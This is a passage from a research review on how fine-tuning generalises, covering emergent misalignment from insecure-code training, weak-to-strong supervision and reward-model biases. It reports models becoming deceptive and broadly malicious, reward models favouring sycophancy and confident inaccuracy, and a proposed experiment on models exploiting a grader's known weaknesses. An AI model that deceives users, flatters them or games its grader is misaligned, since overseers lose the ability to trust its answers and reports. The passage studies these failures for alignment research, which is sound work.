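The unwanted trait doesn't go away completely. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment with various prompts, including a short one about the security of the model's code that didn't mention malice. Training may have tied the trait to certain contexts instead of preventing the model from learning it. The method also needs an instruction that produces the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that the usual instructions often didn't, possibly because the models refused to follow them.

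In principle, developers could apply the same idea to the running example by telling the model to hedge and cite sources in every training prompt. These habits would then need less reinforcement, leaving more of the training signal for honesty. This approach would help only with proxies the developers had thought of. Tan and colleagues also tested it only in training on written answers, though they mention work by Azarbal and colleagues that found a similar method effective in training with rewards.

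### Whether an unconditional change is just easier

Another explanation relies much less on concepts. Every training example contains the bad behaviour, so the model never has to learn when not to produce it. A change that applies to all prompts fits the data as well as one that applies only to code, and it doesn't require the model to distinguish code from other prompts.

The two-feature calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose training has to raise the score of a bad answer by 4 on coding questions, and it can adjust the weights of two shifts, a general one that is active on every prompt and one that is active only on code. If the two are equally available, each contributes 2, so the score of a bad answer rises half as much on unrelated questions as on coding questions. If the general shift has three times the amplitude, it contributes 3.6. If training also includes an equal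 number of unrelated questions with good answers, then with enough training the general weight returns to 0 and the code-only shift contributes the full 4.

An experiment by Tan and colleagues fits this reading well. They trained a model on 6,000 answers with insecure code, whose prompts contained a trigger, and 6,000 with secure code, whose prompts did not. The model learned the condition that the data required and became misaligned only when the trigger was present. But the misalignment still extended to subjects other than code, where no training example had paired the trigger with a good answer.

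The absence of a condition explains why the change reaches other subjects, but not why the change is towards malice. If the direction stood only for vulnerable code, adding it to an answer about politics might do nothing or produce stray code. An unconditional shift can make a model praise dictators only if it changes something general, and the teaching control suggests that the intent behind the code affects what the shift changes. Both explanations can be right. Pretraining would supply the general concept, and nothing in the narrow data would train the model to restrict it.

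Nadaf compares the persona account with a similar rival account, in which narrow fine-tuning has broad effects because the weight changes that serve the task also happen to serve unrelated behaviour. He favours the persona account, partly because the structure existed before fine-tuning, but accepts that most of the movement he measured had nothing to do with intent.

Other recent work suggests that the spread follows regular patterns. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often a trait appears in the subject a model was trained on with how often it appears in a second subject. For each pair of subjects, the relationship between the two rates was nearly the same across model families, sizes and training settings. Training only the first three layers spread the trait further than training only the last three. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) finds that when a model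 is trained under one prompt and tested under another, behaviour spreads more widely if the persona in the training prompt is closer to the model's default. Neither pattern looks like an accident of a particular run, though both could occur with almost any kind of general shift.

The internal measurements also need some caution. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes one difficulty. Thousands of similar examples all push the weights the same way, so a large constant direction may partly result from repetitive data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues similarly note that the brief, narrow fine-tuning in their own study makes the misaligned features unusually easy to find. Ordinary training for honesty would cover many subjects, and its effects might be more conditional and harder to detect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the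 cause of the broad effect is still disputed.

### How far the change reaches honesty

Betley's models were trained to supply flawed code without telling the user, though the training data contained no mention of honesty. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, deception increased more than any other form of misbehaviour in GPT-4o, by 23.1 percentage points. Across the open models, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell significantly in 13 runs, compared with 7 for the broader measure of misalignment. The drop in TruthfulQA scores also tracked progress on the coding task more closely than the broader measure did. In one run, the model became less truthful when it had learned only 5.9% of the task. Truthfulness may therefore be closer than violence or power-seeking to what the models learned from the insecure code.

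The concept of honesty can survive this kind of training even when the model's behaviour gets worse. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. Misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on MASK, a test of whether models say what they believe, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty direction taken from the original model raised the score to 79.4% by one method and 74.6% by another, both higher than before the training. The direction still worked, so the training had changed how much the model acted on honesty without removing the concept. Even with steering, between a fifth and a quarter of the answers were misaligned, so honesty was only part of what had changed.

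Narrow training can also improve behaviour broadly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on about 140 examples of either secure code or correct health advice. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% with the secure code and 0.5% with the health advice. This matches two predictions of the concept view, that training should need few examples and that the effect should carry over to new subjects. But this was an easier task than teaching honesty, because the model was returning to behaviour it had learned thoroughly not long before.

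The narrow habit was harder to reverse. The model further trained only on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one further trained on secure code. The first round of training had apparently strengthened both a general character and a specific habit, and training on good health advice mostly reversed the general character.

Rewards for honest answers could likewise strengthen a whole honest character, such as a careful expert. That might help in case B, since a careful expert would admit that the tests had failed. But careful experts in the training text also hedge, cite sources and defend their reputations, so strengthening the character could strengthen some of the proxies along with the concept.

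## What models learn when the labels are wrong or the grader can be exploited

A model trained on faulty labels might become more accurate than the labels by using a concept it already has, or it might learn to reproduce their errors. To tell which happened, researchers need to know where the labels are wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a small language model label questions with known answers, then trained a much larger model on those labels.

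### A student that knows more than its supervisor

The OpenAI team wanted to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. To find the best score the student could be expected to reach, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels.

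They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

This is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. In an experiment with photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier, which got 56.6% of them right. The student was a simple classifier that used features from a newer network, which had learned from images without any labels. The student scored 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones, so it recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 41.5%.

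On 22 sets of language questions, students typically recovered more than a fifth of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, they could recover over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. They did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred, usually recovering about 10%. This task is the closest to the running example, because developers use models trained on it as graders.

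A student that only copied its supervisor would have done no better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues explain the gains by proposing that the student already represents the task, so the labels only have to bring out that representation. The concept view would give much the same explanation.

### How much of the supervisor the student copies

The students copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor gets 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. A perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 70%. If the student agrees on 80%, it must give the same wrong answer as the supervisor on at least 10% of the questions, a third of the supervisor's mistakes. In all three kinds of task, Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy.

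The copying also got worse during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen every training example once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But finding the peak required the correct answers. Stopping when the student best matched the weak labels gained only about a third as much.

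In the two-feature calculation, a concept that was easier to use than the grader's verdict first gained influence and then lost it in the same way. Burns and colleagues similarly expect that, with unlimited data, a student would learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap.

More surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, though the grader view might lead one to expect more capable models to predict their grader better. Training on human writing strongly rewards a model for learning how people go wrong, but these students' training did little to reward learning how small language models go wrong. Burns and colleagues list this as a major difference between their experiment and human supervision, and warn that it may make their results look too good.

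The copying decreased when the training objective included a term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases, the student's answers matched the truth better than they matched its training labels. For smaller students, the extra term made results slightly worse, perhaps because it also strengthened their mistakes.

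### When the mistakes are easy to predict

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of mistake while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. Their first students were simple classifiers that answered science questions using a larger model's activations. A student trained on randomly flipped labels became much more accurate than those labels, but it barely improved on the supervisor when the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, which let the student reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly.

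This supports the condition in Wentworth's early proposal, that the labels must be too noisy to reveal how people produced them.

In another set of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned language models on labels that were wrong for the longest questions. The models learned these mistakes much faster than the mistakes in labels from a real weak model. When the mistakes were random, the models often kept improving throughout training.

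The most extreme test put the weak supervisor's label into the prompt by ending every question with text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", with "correct" or "incorrect" matching the label. The students then recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original questions. Adding the confidence term raised these figures to 4.6% and about 80%.

The students still had the knowledge that had let them outperform their supervisors. But the verdict was now easy to use and fit the labels perfectly, so training made their answers depend on it. This is good evidence for one part of the grader view, that training will make a model rely on an accurate prediction of the grader if the model already has one. It doesn't show that a model would form such a prediction by itself, because these students only had to copy a word.

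### How easily the student can use what it knows

Burns and colleagues suspected that a student would recover more of the gap if the task was "salient" to it, meaning roughly that the relevant concept was already prominent in its activations. They tested this on the chatbot replies, where recovery was poorest. Before training the student on the weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the replies, without any labels showing which ones people preferred. This raised recovery by roughly 10–20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the ideal moment brought recovery to 30–40%. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the extra training may have taught the student something new as well as making existing knowledge easier to use.

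One experiment used probes to compare the information in a student model's activations with the answers it gives. On some of the language tasks, probes fitted with correct labels to the original model's activations were right 72% of the time, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct labels. After the model had trained on weak labels, probes fitted in the same way were right 78% of the time, noticeably more often than the model itself. Training on partly wrong labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the activations, even though the model still gave some wrong answers.

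Fitting these probes required correct labels, so developers couldn't use them directly on questions they can't check. But the result suggests that a model's answers can become less honest while its activations carry a clearer signal of the truth. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise stresses checking whether the strong model can already answer a question correctly before trying to improve the supervision.

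### Why disagreeing with the labels can help

Later theoretical work tries to explain how a student can improve on its labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes one group of results in which the student gains because it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes. Charikar and colleagues (2024) linked the size of the gain to the misfit, which measures how far the student's predictions remain from the supervisor's labels after training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives their result in this form, where ε is a remainder term:

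student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

An invented example shows why this can be true. Suppose two answers mean the same thing and both deserve an honesty score of 1, but the supervisor gives one 1.4 and the other 0.8. The supervisor's squared error is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. A student that has to score both answers alike will fit these labels best by giving each a score of 1.1. The student's squared error is then 0.02, and its misfit with the supervisor's labels is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Here ε is zero and the two sides are equal. A student that could score the two wordings separately would copy the supervisor's scores and be no more accurate than the supervisor.

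The student benefits because it ignores an irrelevant difference. If the two answers deserved different scores, the same restriction could make the student less accurate. The Bregman paper notes that analyses of this kind often assume the student can represent the truth, without explaining why a larger student is usually needed.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves related limits on the student's error and, like Burns and colleagues, warns that too much training makes the student overfit the weak labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points out that most explanations assume the student has some advantage over its supervisor, such as greater capacity, stronger regularisation (limits on how closely it can fit the data) or early stopping. It questions whether the student needs one, starting with a case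 where both models solve the same kind of linear regression and the student trains to convergence.

These explanations are only partly reassuring for honesty, because a model could still fit a mistake as simple as trusting sources that won't open.

### Training only on answers the grader can check

Developers could try to avoid the problem by training only on questions whose labels they trust and hoping the model generalises to the rest. When Burns and colleagues tried this with chess, models trained on easy puzzles did no better on the hardest ones than the same models without that training, and sometimes did slightly worse. But on the language tasks, large models trained on easy questions often did well overall.

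Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, tested this approach on reward models, which score answers so developers can use them as graders. They fine-tuned LLaMA-30B to choose which of two responses followed an instruction better, then tested it on other kinds of instruction, using 69 pairs of training and test sets.

A model trained on Python problems did well on American history, choosing the better response to 84% of questions. Clymer and colleagues also wrote tests to check whether the models had learned a general concept of following instructions or something else. A simplified example asks for an animal that barks and tells the responder not to use capitals, even though using them would earn $100. The reward models often preferred the disobedient answer. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and responses that repeated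 human misconceptions.

The researchers compared these choices with a simple rule that picks the response to which the original language model assigned a higher probability. The fine-tuned model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples, but chose the response that followed instructions better on only 66%. Its final layer started with random weights, so nothing in its design favoured the more probable response.

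It isn't clear why training produced this preference. Choosing the less surprising response could have been an ordinary proxy, since that response was often the better one in the training data. But models trained on data where this rule worked especially well were only slightly more likely to share its mistakes later (a correlation of 0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest instead, on evidence they describe as weak, that training picks up features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, because these are more salient. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) also traces some of what reward models favour to their pretraining.

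Larger models did better on instructions that were very different from the training data, but not on the tests designed to expose a particular mistake. Their mistakes also overlapped more with those of the familiarity rule. The models had only 3 to 30 billion parameters and are all now old, so the trend may not continue. Still, it suggests that a model can get better at unfamiliar tasks without getting any closer to the intended concept.

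Replacing just 6 of the 650 training examples with separating cases from the test set was often enough to change what the model learned for the better, including in one test of whether it would tell users what they wanted to hear. A preference for short responses was harder to correct. When the shorter response was always the better one in training, the model learned to favour short responses, and it still favoured them after the researchers changed 10% of the examples to ones where the longer response was better. Its training error was almost zero, so it may have memorised the exceptions, as Shah and colleagues' networks apparently did.

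Nearly all the labels were right, so this failure doesn't require a mistaken grader. It fits the proxy view, although a persona is a much broader proxy than hedging or length. Methods that searched for a suitable direction in the activations generalised better than ordinary fine-tuning, but even the best scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 hardest tests.

### Judging the wording or the meaning

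How a reward model computes its score can also affect which feature it learns. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model built from the same language model and trained on the same data with the same objective. An explicit reward model takes a weighted sum of the activations after the whole answer. An implicit one compares the probability the language model gives the answer with the probability it gave before training. Direct preference optimization trains a chatbot as an implicit reward model.

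In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained explicit and implicit models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, using only four agreeing answers and four disagreeing ones. Both kinds of model learned these perfectly, but when the same answers were reworded, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models about 2% of the time. Chance is 50%, so the implicit models had learned almost the opposite of the intended preference for wordings they hadn't seen.

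One-word answers show how implicit and explicit models differ. Suppose a model is trained to prefer "Yes" to "No" and then tested on "Sure" versus "Nope". If the activations stay fixed, training an implicit model changes only the output weights for "Yes" and "No". The probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" may also change, because all the probabilities must add up to one, but they change by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. An explicit model scores the activations, so if "Sure" produces activations like those for "Yes", its score rises too.

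Longer answers can produce the reversal. Rewarding one phrase may lower the probability of another with the same meaning, if the two are alternatives at the same point in a sentence. Razin and colleagues proved the one-word result with the activations fixed, but let all the weights change in their experiments.

Training on larger sets of real preferences gave more mixed results:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
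|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models handled changes of wording better than implicit models did, but not changes of subject. On chat, explicit models also lost accuracy when the wording changed. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models rely more on particular words, but leave open why implicit models sometimes do better on a new subject.

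They also ruled out a more obvious explanation, that an implicit model has the harder job of learning both to write good answers and to recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit model was right 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit one, even though it produced no correct routes.

In the running example, two systems could start with the same concept of honesty, train on the same examples and still differ in how much they rely on the wording, because their training signals reach the activations in different ways.

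### What reward models reward

Other work finds similar biases in many kinds of reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five stylistic biases, including a tendency to score long answers highly whether or not they are helpful. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines five reward models, most of them near the top of a standard leaderboard, and tries to remove the simpler biases by deleting directions that probes find in the models' activations.

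*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with questions in which the user suggested a right or wrong answer. When the relationship between the user's opinion and the correct answer changed after training, a plain reward model's accuracy fell to 47% in the worst case, slightly below the 49% from random scores. That model was a small network on top of BERT, so the result is weak evidence of how badly a current reward model would do.

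These tests require someone to suspect a bias first. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, an OpenAI method that looks for a reward model's preferences without a list of suspected biases. One language model writes a rubric, a set of instructions for grading, and another uses it to judge pairs of answers. Training rewards the first model when these judgements match the reward model's, so over many rounds it learns to write rubrics that reproduce the reward model's choices.

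OpenAI applied this to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew the company's policies. The rubric for ordinary users favoured a confident tone and answers that accepted the user's premise. It gave high marks for concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies", and included a warning that the reward model might penalise excessive caution. The rubric for experts put more weight on accuracy and penalised invented details, including false claims by the model to have taken actions such as sending an email. The two groups also saw different questions and answers, which may explain some of the difference.

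Training against the first of these graders would reward the opposite of the surface mark in the running example. "1652, without question" might well score higher than "Perhaps around 1640, though accounts differ." The reward would then consistently conflict with honesty.

Another result is relevant to Wentworth's point about noise. Rubrics trained to match the reward model were about 76% accurate on new comparisons, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' original choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model had smoothed out the noise in people's preferences. This smoothing gives the next model a cleaner signal, but it may also make the grader easier to predict. It would remove most of people's random mistakes but not a shared liking for confident answers.

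The rubrics only partly describe the reward model. At 76% accuracy, they would get about a quarter of comparisons wrong. They could also describe something that merely correlates with what the reward model uses, as a probe can. Sodhi and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether removing an unwanted preference from a rubric and training on the edited version would reliably remove the behaviour from the resulting chatbot.

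### Random mistakes, systematic mistakes and knowledge of the grader

Whether the mistakes follow a pattern, and whether the model can use that pattern, accounts for many of the differences between these results.

| Training | Mistakes in the labels | What the model had to go on | View the result fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped at random (Burns and colleagues) | Random | No pattern to learn | Concept |
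| Labels from a weaker model (Burns and colleagues) | Systematic, but hard to copy | No description of the supervisor | Concept at first, with more copying later |
| Labels wrong on the longest questions (Burns and colleagues) | Systematic and simple | The length of the question | Proxy, because a rule about length explains the mistakes |
| Supervisor's verdict in the prompt (Burns and colleagues) | Systematic | The verdict itself | Grader, in a limited sense |
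| Judging responses to instructions (Clymer and colleagues) | Few | No description of the grader | Proxy |
| Agreeing answers in four wordings (Razin and colleagues) | None | No description of the grader | Concept for explicit models, proxy for implicit ones |

A more distinctive prediction of the grader view is that a model that knows its grader's weaknesses before reward training begins should exploit even those it was never rewarded for exploiting. Researchers could test this by inventing a grader with 20 strange preferences, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate, and training a model on documents that describe them. They would then reward the model for satisfying ten of them and see whether it also began to satisfy the other ten.

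If it did, separate habits for the first ten would not explain the result. The rewards would have to have strengthened something that connects all 20, most obviously that the same grader favors them. To check this, the researchers could give another model documents that describe the same 20 habits without linking them to a grader. If rewarding the first ten then had no effect on the rest, the first model's knowledge of the grader would be the likely cause of the original result.

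The documents could also cause much of the result by themselves. If they state that AI models tend to exploit these preferences, a model may learn to do so by imitating the AI models in the text. The researchers would need to measure how often the model satisfied all 20 preferences after training on the documents but before receiving any reward. Only the later increase on the ten unrewarded preferences would show what the rewards had strengthened. Even a large increase would not show whether a model could discover a grader's weaknesses without a list, though pretraining may already have supplied a list of some human weaknesses.
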